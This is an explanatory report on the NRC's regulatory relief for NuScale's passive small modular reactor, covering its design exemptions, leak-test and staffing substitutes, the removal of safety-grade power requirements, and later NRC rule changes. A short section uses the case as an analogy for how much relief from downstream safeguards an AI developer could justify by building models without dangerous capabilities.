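# Regulatory relief for passive reactor design: NuScale's exemptions, scaled emergency planning zones, and what they suggest for AI models built without dangerous capabilities

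## The NuScale reactor and the rules it was measured against

NuScale Power is an American company that designs small modular reactors, which are far smaller than the reactors in an ordinary power station. A factory can build them as units, and a utility can install several at a time. NuScale's reactor relies on passive safety, so it uses gravity, convection and condensation for protection where other reactors use pumps and powered equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, wrote most of its safety requirements with large pumped reactors in mind, and it exempted NuScale from several of them. A separate 2023 NRC rule lets small and new reactors replace the customary 10-mile emergency planning zone with one sized by the calculated radiation dose from an accident. The exemptions and the rule are both forms of regulatory relief, meaning permission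 to omit, reduce or replace a safeguard that the general rules require.

NuScale's first design, US600, has up to twelve reactor modules of 50 megawatts of electricity (MWe) each. Its successor, US460, has six modules of 77 MWe. The description below covers US600 because the main arguments over regulatory relief began with that design.

### One module and its heat

A NuScale module is a steel vessel inside another steel vessel, standing in a pool. The inner one, the reactor pressure vessel, is about 58 feet tall and 9 feet across. It holds the core, steam generators and pressurizer, which are separate large components joined by pipes in a conventional pressurized water reactor. The core sits at the bottom and has 37 fuel assemblies of half the usual height. Two steam generators, wound as helical coils, sit above it. The pressurizer at the top uses electric heaters and a water spray to hold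 the pressure at about 1,850 pounds per square inch so that the water below does not boil. Each module produces 160 megawatts of heat. These figures come from the NRC's *Introduction and General Discussion*, the opening chapter of its staff's safety evaluation of US600.

NuScale's steam generators sit inside the reactor vessel, so the design has no large coolant pipes that could suddenly rupture. That accident has traditionally determined the size of emergency cooling systems at large plants. The vessel also has no openings below the top of the core through which water could drain.

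The outer vessel is the containment. It is 76 feet tall and 15 feet across, much smaller than the domed containment building at a large plant. Operators keep a vacuum between the two vessels. The vacuum insulates the inner vessel like the wall of a thermos, so that vessel needs no added insulation that could break loose as debris. The vacuum also makes leaks easy to spot and leaves little oxygen to burn with any hydrogen. Up to twelve modules stand in one pool, each partly submerged in its own bay, and the pool's surface is about six feet below ground level.

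In normal running the core heats the water around it. The hot water is lighter, so it rises through a central channel, turns over at the top and comes down around the outside of the steam generator tubes, where it gives up its heat. Cooler and heavier, it sinks through the gap along the vessel wall and enters the core again from below. Separate water inside the tubes boils, and the steam drives a turbine. The push behind the loop is the difference in weight between the cold column and the hot one:

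$$\Delta p = (\rho_{cold} - \rho_{hot})\, g\, H$$

Here ρ is the density of the water, g is gravitational acceleration and H is roughly the height of the steam generators above the core. More heat widens the density difference and speeds up the flow, so the flow adjusts to the core's heat output without a reactor coolant pump. The driving force is weak compared with a pump's, which is one reason the vessel is tall and the fuel is short.

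Dropping the control rods stops the chain reaction, but the radioactive fission products keep decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat starts at roughly 6 or 7 percent of full power and falls below 1 percent within a day. A NuScale module produces about 10 megawatts of it at first and less than 2 a day later, while a large reactor with a heat output of 3,000 megawatts starts at around 200. Much of the case for passive cooling depends on this difference.

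In an ordinary shutdown, the normal feedwater and steam equipment removes the decay heat. If that equipment fails, the decay heat removal system takes over. Steam from the steam generators passes into condensers in the pool, turns back to water and flows down into the steam generators by gravity. The reactor vessel stays shut throughout, and its own water keeps circulating as before.

The emergency core cooling system (ECCS) cools the core if coolant escapes from the reactor vessel. It reuses the water already in the module, without pumps to inject more. It consists of five valves, all closed in normal operation: three vent valves on the vessel's head and two recirculation valves lower down on its side. When they open, steam rushes out of the top into the containment, where pressure and temperature jump. The steam condenses on the containment's steel wall, which has pool water on the other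 side, and collects at the bottom. Once this water stands high enough outside the reactor vessel, it flows back in through the recirculation valves, down to the core, and boils again. When the coolant has dropped below boiling point, conduction through the vessel walls into the pool is enough to remove the heat.

Two features of this cycle caused trouble in the NRC's review. The valves have to open at the right time, and steam leaves most of the dissolved boron behind, so the returning water has little of the boron that helps keep the chain reaction shut down.

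The plant has batteries and backup diesel generators, but the NRC (2023) accepted in its certification rule that no safety function needs them. The plant therefore has no Class 1E power, meaning electrical supply built and qualified to the NRC's safety-grade standard.

### What the rules expect of a large plant

A large reactor that loses its coolant needs pumps running very soon, and the pumps need electricity. The General Design Criteria (GDC), the numbered minimum design requirements for US water-cooled reactors, therefore call for power from both the grid and an on-site source. Operators usually use safety-grade diesel generators and batteries for the on-site power. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami knocked out nearly all of that equipment, and three cores melted.

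Under the single-failure criterion, a safety system must still work when any one of its active components fails, so designers install at least two sets of pumps, valves and power supplies and keep them apart. The criterion reflects a broader principle, defence in depth, which calls for independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on only one. The fuel cladding, the reactor vessel and the containment are physical layers, emergency cooling is another layer, and the last is emergency planning for the public outside the site. For large plants, this planning has meant an emergency planning zone (EPZ) with a radius of about 10 miles, within which authorities prepare to evacuate people or shelter them from a radioactive plume.

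Engineers estimate how well the layers work with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and trace what happens as each safety system in turn works or fails. The core damage frequency (CDF) adds up the paths that end in damaged fuel:

$$\text{CDF} = \sum_i f_i\, p_i$$

where f is how many times a year a starting event occurs and p is the probability that the safety systems then fail to protect the core. Some invented numbers help here. Suppose that a plant loses grid power once in 20 years and that each of its two diesel generators fails one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 2,500, and the plant loses all power once in 50,000 years. Now suppose that one time in 200 a single cause, say a flood, disables both. That alone happens once in 4,000 years and swamps the first figure.

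A passive design removes diesel failures from this sum. The remaining failures are more unusual, such as a valve that sticks or a flow that stalls, and NuScale has no operating record for them because no module has ever run. NuScale bases its claim of a lower core damage frequency than today's fleet on analysis and testing. The PRA also affected how closely the NRC staff reviewed each piece of equipment. They gave the most rigorous review to equipment that was both safety-related and risk-significant. For equipment that was neither, they mostly just checked that its failure would not harm anything important.

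PRA and defence in depth can lead to different conclusions here about whether to drop a layer. Someone who trusts the calculated frequency will see little loss in dropping it, but anyone who wants the layers because the calculation may have missed something will ask what else would catch the mistake.

The small core also helps limit the consequences of an accident. A 160-megawatt core holds roughly a twentieth as much radioactive material as the core of a large reactor, which reduces the source term. The source term is the amount, kind and timing of the radioactive material assumed to escape. But twelve modules in one pool produce 1,920 megawatts of heat, well over half the output of a large reactor, so the plant gets the full benefit of the small source term only if an accident stays in the module where it began.

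NuScale and its critics disagreed from early on about why its design needed exemptions, which are formal NRC decisions that a named requirement does not apply to a given design or plant. Utility Dive reported in August 2020 that Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, accused NuScale of cutting costs by "seeking exemptions from critical safety and security regulations". NuScale answered that the rules were "premised on large active designs", so each innovation needed an exemption, and that the result was a safer plant. Both can be partly right. A rule requiring backup power for pumps has no obvious use in a plant without pumps, but it also gave operators electricity for problems nobody had foreseen. Most of the work in an exemption is sorting out which purposes the rule serves.

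### Approval, certification and licence

Headlines about NuScale's "approval" conflate decisions of different weight. The eCFR's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants*, the government's online text of the relevant regulations, defines a standard design approval as an approval by the NRC staff and a design certification as an approval by the Commission itself, the appointed commissioners who head the agency. Neither allows anyone to build a plant. To build and operate one, a utility needs a combined licence, which joins a construction permit and an operating licence for a particular plant, or it can get the two separately under the older process.

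A design approval binds the staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the independent expert body that reviews the staff's findings. Both must rely on it when a utility's application cites the design, unless there is significant new information or other good cause. It does not bind the Commission or the boards that hold licensing hearings (eCFR, *Finality of standard design approvals; information requests*). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2019) warned reactor developers that issues settled in a design approval can come up again in a later certification or in a plant's hearings.

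Certification is harder to undo. The Commission issues it as a regulation after public comment. Under the eCFR's *Finality of standard design certifications*, the Commission can change the certified information only through another rulemaking, on stated grounds. The NRC's 2025 rule, *Revising the Duration of Design Certifications*, extended the term from 15 years to 40 for both existing and new certifications. A certification can still leave specific issues unresolved for whoever applies to build the reactor, and NuScale's left three.

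### From the first application to the present

NuScale grew out of work at Oregon State University in the early 2000s. The company applied for certification of its US600 design on 31 December 2016, and the NRC began its review in March 2017. The Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* reports that the application ran to 12,000 pages, with more than 2 million further pages provided for audits, and that the review took just under 42 months. NRC staff published their final safety evaluation in August 2020 and issued a standard design approval on 11 September. The Department had expected certification by August 2021, but the Commission's rule did not take effect until 21 February 2023.

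By then NuScale was selling a more powerful module. Its first customer, a group of Utah municipal utilities, had planned twelve 60 MWe modules at the Idaho National Laboratory, with the first running in 2029. Lyman had complained in 2020 that the design under certification was not the one the company meant to sell, and NuScale replied that the extra power only used up large existing margins. NuScale raised the output further, to 77 MWe. NuScale and the utilities cancelled the Idaho project in November 2023.

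The NRC accepted the US460 application in July 2023, and NRC (2025) announced the approval on 29 May 2025, less than two years later. NRC staff issued this approval, and only US600 is certified, although NuScale refers to its "designs" as certified in its releases.

No NuScale plant in the United States has a licence, and none is under construction. The NRC's *NuScale Power, LLC* page, last updated in March 2026, lists only pre-application discussions for combined licences. The most advanced prospect is with the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company. In its 2025 results, NuScale Power (2026) described a nonbinding agreement for up to 6 gigawatts between TVA and NuScale's commercial partner, ENTRA1 Energy. By the third-quarter results of 2026, ENTRA1 and TVA were still talking, and the progress NuScale Power (2026) reported was a contract with the Korean manufacturer Doosan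 Enerbility to make the upper part of the first module. In Benzinga's *NuScale Power Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the chief executive still called the TVA plant "potential".

A competitor got a construction permit before NuScale did. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reported that the NRC issued it at the end of September 2026 for a GE Vernova Hitachi small modular reactor at TVA's Clinch River site in Tennessee. No NuScale plant is operating, so the arguments over NuScale's relief have relied entirely on written analysis and test facilities.

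### The question for AI models

Some AI developers now try to remove a danger from their models at the design stage, as NuScale did for its reactor. A developer can, for example, filter texts on making pathogens out of the training data so that the model never learns the subject. In this report, "designed inability" means that a model lacks a dangerous capability because of how its developer built it. Downstream safeguards are protections applied after the model or reactor exists, such as misuse filters and account checks for a model, or evacuation planning for a reactor. The question is how much relief from downstream safeguards a developer could justify by showing designed inability. The NuScale case is relevant because a regulator had to decide, one requirement at a time, how much weight to give a claim of built-in safety and what evidence the claim needed.

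## How a design earns an exemption

The test for an exemption is in section 50.12 of the NRC's regulations, which is less than a page long and has not changed since 1985. Under the eCFR's *Specific exemptions*, the Commission has to find that the law allows the exemption, that it "will not present an undue risk to the public health and safety", and that it is consistent with national defence and security. Those findings are not enough. The Commission will not consider a request unless at least one of six special circumstances is also present:

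- The requirement conflicts with another NRC requirement.
- Applying the requirement would not serve its underlying purpose, or is not necessary to achieve that purpose.
- Compliance would cost far more than the NRC had in mind when it adopted the rule, or far more than others in a similar position pay.
- The exemption brings a safety benefit that makes up for any safety it takes away.
- The relief is temporary, and the applicant has tried in good faith to comply.
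- Some other material circumstance exists that the NRC did not consider when it adopted the rule, and an exemption would be in the public interest. If this is the only ground, the agency's senior staff officer has to consult the Commission first.

NuScale relied mostly on the underlying purpose of each rule, which can justify an exemption in two situations. A rule may do nothing for safety at a particular plant because the equipment or hazard it deals with is absent. Or the hazard may be real, but the design handles it in another way.

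Whether a plant qualifies for an exemption depends heavily on how broadly the NRC states the rule's purpose, and section 50.12 gives no method for deciding what that purpose is. Suppose a rule required every cooling pump to have a backup. If the rule's purpose is to keep a pump working, no plant could be exempted. If its purpose is to keep the core cool, a plant that cools its core without pumps would qualify. If its purpose is to protect the public, any plant with a low enough calculated dose could be exempted from this rule and nearly every other one.

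"No undue risk" is also a weaker standard than "no added risk". An exemption may legally make a plant somewhat less safe, and one of the six grounds explicitly allows this. The law is stricter about later departures from the NuScale design than about the exemptions the design originally received. When a utility asks to change the certified core of the design, the eCFR's *Appendix G to Part 52*, the NuScale certification rule, also requires the Commission to refuse any change that would significantly reduce the safety the design provides.

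The NRC kept almost the same wording for this test in Part 53, its newer licensing framework written to suit any reactor technology (eCFR, *Specific exemptions*).

### The seventeen requests

In each request, NuScale described the rule, the exemption it wanted and the effect on its compliance, then gave a technical basis and a regulatory basis. *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process*, by the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research group that favours nuclear power, counted 17 exemptions. The certification rule gives the same total if the two halves of the leak-test request are counted as one, with sixteen numbered entries for the design plus control-room staffing. The Commission granted all the exemptions.

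The NRC does not sort exemptions by type of argument. The table below does, with the reasons cut down to their gist.

| Kind of argument | What NuScale may omit or change | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function not needed | Vents at the high points of the reactor coolant system | 50.46a; 50.34(f)(2)(vi) | Trapped gas would not stop the cooling flow |
| Function not needed | Emergency power for the pressurizer heaters | 50.34(f)(2)(xiii) | Cooling after shutdown does not depend on the heaters |
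| Function not needed | Emergency power for the pressurizer level gauge | 50.34(f)(2)(xx) | Operators do not need the reading to keep the core cool |
| Function not needed | Safety-grade electric power and its testing | GDC 17 and 18; power clauses of GDC 34, 35, 38, 41 and 44 | No safety function needs electricity |
| Function not needed | Equipment outside the control room for reaching cold shutdown | GDC 19 | Passive cooling keeps the module safely shut down without it |
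| Function not needed | A supply of extra coolant for small leaks | GDC 33 | The module keeps and reuses its own water |
| Function not needed | Parts of the prescribed calculation for loss-of-coolant accidents | Appendix K | Most of them describe conditions that NuScale's core does not reach |
| Purpose met another way | Sampling of coolant and containment after an accident | 50.34(f)(2)(viii) | Monitors show the state of the core |
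| Purpose met another way | Containment valves that close on a high-radiation signal | 50.34(f)(2)(xiv)(E) | Other signals close them |
| Purpose met another way | Fuel tubes made of one of the two alloys that the rule names | 50.46(a)(1)(i) | A newer zirconium alloy meets the same limits |
| Purpose met another way | Separate equipment to trip the turbine if the control rods fail to drop | 50.62(c)(1) | The protection system has diverse equipment built in |
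| Purpose met another way | Pressure and functional tests of containment cooling | GDC 40 | The cooling surface is a steel wall that workers can inspect |
| Purpose met another way | The leak test of the whole containment | GDC 52; Appendix J, Type A | A pressure test, local leak tests and full inspection replace it |
| Purpose met another way | Isolation valves in set positions on pipes through the containment wall | GDC 55, 56 and 57 | Both valves, or a closed loop of pipe, sit outside the wall |
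| Requirement not met, consequence tolerable | Control of hydrogen in the containment | 50.44(c)(2) | The containment can withstand a burn |
| Requirement not met, consequence tolerable | Keeping the core shut down with the most effective control rod stuck out | GDC 27 | The fuel stays cool through a small return to power |
| Substitute rule | The usual minimum number of control-room operators | 50.54(m) | The NRC wrote a staffing rule for NuScale |

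The exemptions are narrower than they look in this list, because each covers only "portions of" a rule. NuScale still has to remove decay heat, cool the core in an emergency and cool the containment, as GDC 34, 35 and 38 require. It is exempt only from their clauses on electric power.

Some rows could be classified differently. Extra coolant for small leaks is in the "not needed" group, but one could equally say that water returning from the containment does the same job. The classification affects what a reviewer has to be convinced of, which is that the hazard is absent if the function is unnecessary, or that the substitute works if something else performs it.

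The two exemptions that rely on a tolerable consequence are harder to justify because they require a broader reading of the rules. The hydrogen rule requires a containment either to hold an atmosphere that cannot burn or to keep hydrogen below a set concentration. NuScale's containment is not designed to do either in the prescribed way, so its case depends on reading the rule as aiming to keep the containment intact. The case for an exemption from GDC 27 similarly relies on the fuel staying cool, rather than the core staying shut down.

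The Breakthrough Institute, like NuScale, blamed the rules for the number of exemptions, and it recommended dropping prescriptive standards that are irrelevant to new designs. This is persuasive for the pressurizer heaters, since nobody gains from a formal finding that a passive plant does not need emergency power for them. It is much less persuasive for hydrogen and control rods, because a small water-cooled reactor can still produce hydrogen and a control rod can still stick. Those rules are relevant even if the NRC accepts a different outcome.

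### The containment leak test

A containment must hold what escapes from the reactor, so the NRC requires operators to check it for leaks. Appendix J to Part 50 sets out three kinds of test. In a Type A test, workers pressurise the whole containment and measure how fast it leaks. The other two check the places where a leak is most likely. Type B covers hatches, seals and similar openings, and Type C covers the isolation valves. GDC 52 requires a containment that can undergo the Type A test at its design pressure. The NRC described the purpose as assuring that the containment stays leak-tight and that any leakage stays within the permitted rate.

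The Type A test is especially valuable at a large plant, where the containment is typically a concrete building with a steel liner. Inspectors can't see the back of the liner, so a hole in it may be detectable only through the loss of air during the test.

NuScale asked to drop both the containment leak test and the design feature that makes the test possible. It argued that its containment differs from those at existing plants in two ways that rule out unknown leakage paths. The containment is a pressure vessel, so the pressure test it must pass before entering service would reveal a flaw in its design or manufacture. Workers can also inspect all of it, inside and out, so they can find flaws from ageing that might lead to a leak.

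NRC staff agreed, on the strength of a package of other checks:

- Before service, the vessel undergoes a test with water at design pressure and passes only if there is no visible leakage.
- At each refuelling, the operator carries out the Type B and Type C tests.
- For the rest of the vessel's life, the operator inspects it periodically and observes the entire surface for degradation or new leakage paths.

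NuScale described these checks in a technical report that the certification rule incorporates, so the checks are conditions of using the design. A utility can depart from them only through the rule's procedure for changes.

The water test that replaces the Type A test is done once and gives only a pass or a fail, whereas a Type A test measures the leak rate of the whole vessel and operators repeat it over the life of a plant. After the water test, the case for the exemption depends on inspectors noticing defects and on local tests covering every place where a leak could start. Relying on these is reasonable for a steel vessel that can be inspected on both faces, but it would not be for a lined concrete building. The weakness is that they could miss a leakage path nobody has thought of, which a whole-vessel test is good at finding. NuScale in effect replied that a vessel like this has no such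 paths, but no operating module exists to check that against.

The NRC's proposed rule exempted the design from GDC 52 but did not exempt future operators from the Type A test, so a utility would have had to perform a test for which its containment was not built. A commenter pointed out the omission, and the NRC added the exemption to the final rule. It did not ask for comments again, reasoning that the proposal had already given notice that NuScale's need for Type A testing was in question and that nobody had objected.

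This relief would be hard to take back, because the capability for a Type A test is difficult to add to a containment later and the certification protects the design from most new requirements.

### Six operators for twelve modules

NuScale made a different kind of request on staffing, which is an operating rule. NRC regulations set the minimum number of licensed operators on site, in the control room and at the controls, and these minimums are conditions of every power reactor's licence. Two of the requirements did not fit NuScale's design. The staffing table has no entry for more than two reactors run from one control room, and another clause requires a licensed operator at the controls for each fuelled reactor, which would mean twelve at a full NuScale plant. In September 2015 NuScale proposed that six licensed operators run up to twelve modules from a single control room.

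NuScale proposed new staffing minimums to replace the old one, rather than only asking the NRC to waive it, and headed its argument "Justification for Rulemaking". NRC staff listed NUREG-1791, a guide for judging requests to depart from the operator staffing rules, among their review criteria. They also had NuScale's studies of how the plant divides work between people and automation, which tasks remain for the operators, and how the proposed crew performed in a validation exercise. Appendix G incorporates these studies, including the validation results of December 2016.

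The substitute rule is quite detailed. Whenever any module is running, each shift needs at least three senior operators and three operators on site. With no module running, the minimum is one senior operator and two operators. A senior operator holds a higher licence and can direct the others. Appendix G also fixes where some of them have to be:

- While any module is running, a senior operator stays in the control room, a second licensed person stays at the controls, and a third stays within the control-room area.
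- While there is fuel in any module, running or not, one senior operator has responsibility for the whole plant and at least one licensed person is in the control room.
- When workers load or move fuel, or move a module that contains fuel, a senior operator supervises directly and has no other duties.

The minimum is six operators whether one module is running or twelve. Six people are plenty for a single 50 MWe module, but with twelve running there are two modules per operator, and only one operator has to be at the controls. That works if the operators rarely have anything urgent to do, so the staffing relief depends on the claim that the modules cool themselves. The hard case would be an earthquake that disturbed every module at once. If several modules then needed prompt action by hand, the arguments for six operators and for passive cooling would both fail.

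The Breakthrough Institute had complained that utilities would need their own exemptions to use the number of operators NuScale recommends. Under the final rule, a utility that uses the certified design follows the substitute rule and does not have to request an exemption.

The Commission kept more freedom over staffing than over the design itself. Appendix G does not treat operating requirements as settled, and the Commission reserves the right to impose them on a future plant by rule, order or licence condition. A public commenter objected that the staff had fully reviewed both staffing and leak testing, and that matters with a finished safety review and a chance for public comment should count as resolved (NRC, 2022). The reservation is still in the rule. Under its backfitting rule, the NRC would have to justify a change to requirements it has fully reviewed, but it could add operators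 to a NuScale control room far more easily than it could add a capability to the containment.

### From exemptions to general rules

A substitute staffing rule for NuScale doesn't cover the next company that wants to run ten small reactors from one room, so that company has to make its own case. The NRC now wants to reduce this repetition, and Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, told it to revise its regulations wholesale. On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) announced a large package of proposed changes to reactor licensing. Mike Franovich, an NRC research official, says in the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* that the goal is to not regulate by exemptions.

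The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would explicitly allow departures from the General Design Criteria (GDC) without an exemption, which is the most important change for a company in NuScale's position. Seven of the seventeen rows in the table concern the GDC, including electric power, the stuck control rod and the design half of the leak-test request. Two new sections, 50.220 and 52.220, would also let applicants propose their own acceptance criteria in place of prescriptive requirements, if those criteria rest on risk estimates or measured performance. Some of the other rows might be handled this way. The Type A leak test is in Appendix J and the staffing minimums are in section 50.54, so both would still need an exemption, a substitute rule or an accepted alternative.

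The proposal would also loosen control over designs the NRC has already certified, including NuScale's. A utility now needs an exemption to depart from a design's certified description. Under the proposal, it could do so without NRC approval if, among other criteria, the change caused no more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident. The NRC cited the construction of Vogtle Units 3 and 4, two large reactors in Georgia, where some changes that needed approval may not have been important to safety. A related change would let operators use calculated risk figures to show that an increase is minimal, and the NRC is considering whether to extend that to certified designs.

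The NRC expects the whole package, which also covers emergency planning, fuel and licence renewal, to save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the package "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*, 2026).

If NuScale had not needed exemptions, most of its requests would probably have had much the same outcome. It would still have had to persuade the staff that trapped gas does not stop the flow, or that inspection can replace a leak test. But nobody would have had to identify a special circumstance for each departure from the GDC. That step is useful because it makes the NRC state the purpose of a rule before agreeing to waive it, which matters most where the design does not meet the requirement and the argument is that the result is tolerable. The exemption process also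 leaves a public list. Anyone can read the NuScale entries in Appendix G in five minutes and see what the design does not have, while finding the same departures in a safety analysis of several thousand pages would take much longer.

The licensing package is still a proposal. It appeared in the Federal Register on 16 July 2026, and the comment period ended on 31 August.

On 22 October 2026, the NRC finalised a smaller rule on reactors that the Department of Energy or the Pentagon has already tested, according to Defense Daily's *NRC Finalizes DoE, Pentagon-Authorized Reactor Regulatory Path*. Companies can now plan to reuse analyses and test data from those demonstrations when they apply for a commercial licence. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* explained that applicants have to identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial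 plant, including those in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

This rule would change the evidence that can support an exemption request, but not the legal test in section 50.12. For example, a company that wanted to skip a whole-containment leak test could submit leak records from a reactor that had run at a military base. NuScale had no comparable records, and the rule does little for it now.

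The NRC received 136 submissions on the proposal. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that it could bypass independent civilian oversight. Some of the data might be classified, and the two departments use different risk thresholds and containment protocols from those for commercial reactors. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the NRC replied that the rule changes no underlying requirement and does not let the agency skip an independent review. The agency added a subsection to make that explicit.

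That answer deals fairly well with the worry about thresholds, because a measured leak rate is the same whoever measures it, and the NRC can compare it with its own limit. It does not help much with classified data, which outside critics cannot examine. It also assumes that the NRC has enough experienced people to do the independent review. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the agency had been losing its most senior staff and would replace them with "interns and fellows".

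Companion guidance took effect on 23 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). Its use is voluntary. The rule is being published separately, according to the NRC's notice, and takes effect 30 days after it appears in the Federal Register. An earlier draft of the guidance would have let reviewers "appropriately adjust the focus and depth" of their work on features that another department had already reviewed, as the National Law Review's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* (2026) reported. Under that draft, a company would still have had to show that it met every requirement, but the NRC might have checked some of its claims less closely.

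## Cooling the core without safety-grade power

NuScale's broadest exemption, from GDC 17, GDC 18 and the power clauses of other criteria, removed the requirement for safety-grade electricity. Because the batteries are not safety-grade, NuScale's accident analyses assume that direct current power has failed. The safety case therefore depends on a small mechanical valve to do a job that a safety-grade battery could otherwise have done.

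### Why a large reactor needs diesel generators

GDC 17 requires one electrical supply from the grid and another on the site, and each must be sufficient without the other. During events that a plant should expect at least once in its life, such as a turbine trip, each supply must be able to keep the fuel and the reactor's pressure-holding parts within their design limits. After a more serious accident, it must be able to keep the core cool and the containment intact. The on-site supply must do this despite a single failure. Grid power must come through two physically separate circuits, one of which must be available within a few seconds of a loss-of-coolant accident.

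GDC 18 requires that operators be able to inspect the wiring and switchboards and test the full sequence that brings the emergency supplies into operation. Several other criteria apply the two-supply requirement to individual systems. For example, the system that removes decay heat must work on either grid power or on-site power alone.

The rules are strict because decay heat does not wait for repairs. A common rule of thumb, which runs a little high, gives the heat at t seconds after shutdown as a fraction of full power:

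$$\frac{P(t)}{P_0} \approx 0.066\, t^{-0.2}$$

Adding this up from shutdown to time t gives the total heat:

$$\frac{E(t)}{P_0} \approx 0.0825\, t^{0.8}$$

After 72 hours the total decay heat equals about 1,770 seconds, or half an hour, of running at full power. For a reactor with a heat output of 3,000 megawatts, that would boil away more than 2,000 tonnes of water, nearly an Olympic swimming pool. Large plants normally use pumps instead to carry the heat to a river, the sea or a cooling tower, and most of those pumps need electricity. The storm or earthquake that stopped the reactor may also have brought down the grid lines, so diesel generators on the site provide backup power.

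One NuScale module would boil away about 125 tonnes of water in the same three days, and it already stands in a pool. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC agrees NuScale SMR needs no back-up power* (2018), every US nuclear plant still had to have Class 1E power supplies in January 2018.

### A test for each function

In October 2015, before applying for certification, NuScale made its case to the NRC in a topical report, a document that lets the staff settle one technical matter in advance so that later applications can cite it. The staff approved the report on 13 December 2017. *NuScale Power, LLC Submittal of the Approved Version of NuScale Topical Report* (Bergman, 2018) contains the approved text and the staff's evaluation.

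Electrical equipment is Class 1E if it is essential to shutting the reactor down in an emergency, isolating the containment, cooling the core, removing heat from the reactor and containment, or otherwise preventing a significant release of radioactive material. NuScale started from this definition and determined whether achieving and maintaining each function required electricity. Only the functions that did needed a Class 1E supply, and an ordinary supply was enough for the rest.

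NuScale pointed out that the industry already reasons this way about control rods. At some existing plants, the coils that hold the rods up run on an ordinary power supply, because the rods drop into the core when the current stops. NuScale claimed that its other safety functions work the same way.

| Safety function | Criteria the staff checked | What does the job in a NuScale module |
|---|---|---|
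| Stopping the chain reaction | GDC 20, 26, 27 | Control rods fall by gravity |
| Cooling the core | GDC 10, 34, 35 | Decay heat removal system; ECCS |
| Keeping the reactor's pressure boundary sound | GDC 15 | Protection against overpressure that needs no power |
| Isolating the containment | GDC 54 to 57 | Valves that close without power |
| Keeping the containment intact | GDC 16, 38, 41, 50 | Steam condenses on a steel wall cooled by the pool |

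The staff approved the method and a list of "conditions of applicability", which are features a plant must have to use it. The first part of the list covers the safety functions in the table and other needs, such as a habitable control room and spent fuel monitoring. The plant must meet all of these without electricity, and the staff looked for at least 72 hours of safe shutdown under that condition. The second part sets requirements for the remaining electrical equipment.

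Outsiders can't check much of this list because NuScale treated the wording of most of the conditions as proprietary, and the public copy of the staff's evaluation leaves it blank. A reader can see that a given condition is supposed to satisfy GDC 34, but not what the condition is.

The test also shows little about whether losing power could cause a problem, only whether a function needs power. A control rod that falls when the current stops is an ideal case, because a falling rod is safe at any time. An emergency cooling valve that opens when the current stops is a harder case, because opening at full reactor pressure causes the sort of accident the valve exists to deal with.

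### The staff's conditions

The staff found this gap in an example NuScale had included to show how the method works. In the example, an ordinary mishap caused the ECCS valves to open, which released reactor coolant into the containment. The staff asked why this did not count as a small event turning into a larger one, since the plant lost one of the barriers between the fuel and the outside world.

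NuScale replied that opening a valve on purpose is different from a pressure boundary failing because a component breaks. It said that existing reactors also open relief valves, and that a ban would rule out any design that deliberately lowers the pressure to cool the core safely. The comparison with existing reactors did not persuade the staff. In a NuScale module, the coolant rushes directly into the containment and raises the pressure there, and the module then depends on the containment to hold the water and return it to the core. A mishap expected at least once in a plant's life would therefore require the use of a barrier that is supposed to be held in reserve.

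So the staff attached a condition. NuScale had to estimate how often such a mishap would realistically coincide with the ECCS opening, including when the direct-current supply or a pilot valve failed and caused it to open. It then had to show that the combination was not expected during a module's lifetime.

A second condition required NuScale to show that safety-related equipment alone could bring the reactor to a safe shutdown without electricity, with a margin for a stuck control rod, or to justify a less strict standard. That second option mattered for the later exemption from GDC 27.

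NuScale also had to show that no design-basis accident requires an operator to act. This condition also supports the later staffing relief. The remaining two conditions required the batteries to meet earthquake standards and have an adequate quality programme.

The approval applied only to NuScale. NuScale had written the report so that any passive plant could use it, but the ACRS told the staff in July 2017 that it was acceptable only for NuScale's electrical design, and the staff agreed that September. Another company can use the approach if it justifies doing so for its own reactor. The restriction seems right to me because anyone can ask whether a function needs power, but the evidence for the answer comes from a particular reactor.

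The 2017 approval covered a method rather than a plant, so the headline that NuScale "needs no back-up power" went too far. The decision on the plant came in 2020, in *Electric Power*, a chapter of the NRC staff's safety evaluation of the US600. The staff found that the design met the conditions and approved the exemptions. They read the purpose of GDC 17 as ensuring enough power for the safety functions. Since no safety function needed power, the design met that purpose without a safety-grade supply. NuScale had also relied on the catch-all ground for exemptions, but the staff made no finding on it because one ground was enough.

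### What electricity still does

During normal operation, the plant's own turbines supply its electrical equipment through the switchyard. The grid is a secondary source, and NuScale says the plant could run at a site with no grid. Besides the backup diesels, the design includes an auxiliary power source whose type the utility would choose.

Each US600 module has its own batteries, and another set serves the whole plant. They supply direct current to the emergency lights in the control room and to the instruments that operators would read after an accident. The current also holds the ECCS valves shut during normal operation.

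The NRC's guidance on accident instruments sorts readings by their use. Operators use some to decide when to take an action that no automatic system will take. NuScale has none of these, on the condition that no accident requires operators to act. Others show whether the safety functions are working, or whether a barrier such as the fuel cladding is about to fail or has failed. The guidance calls for Class 1E power for both kinds, but the staff noted in the 2017 evaluation that the regulations do not require it. NuScale therefore needed an acceptable alternative to the guidance rather than another exemption.

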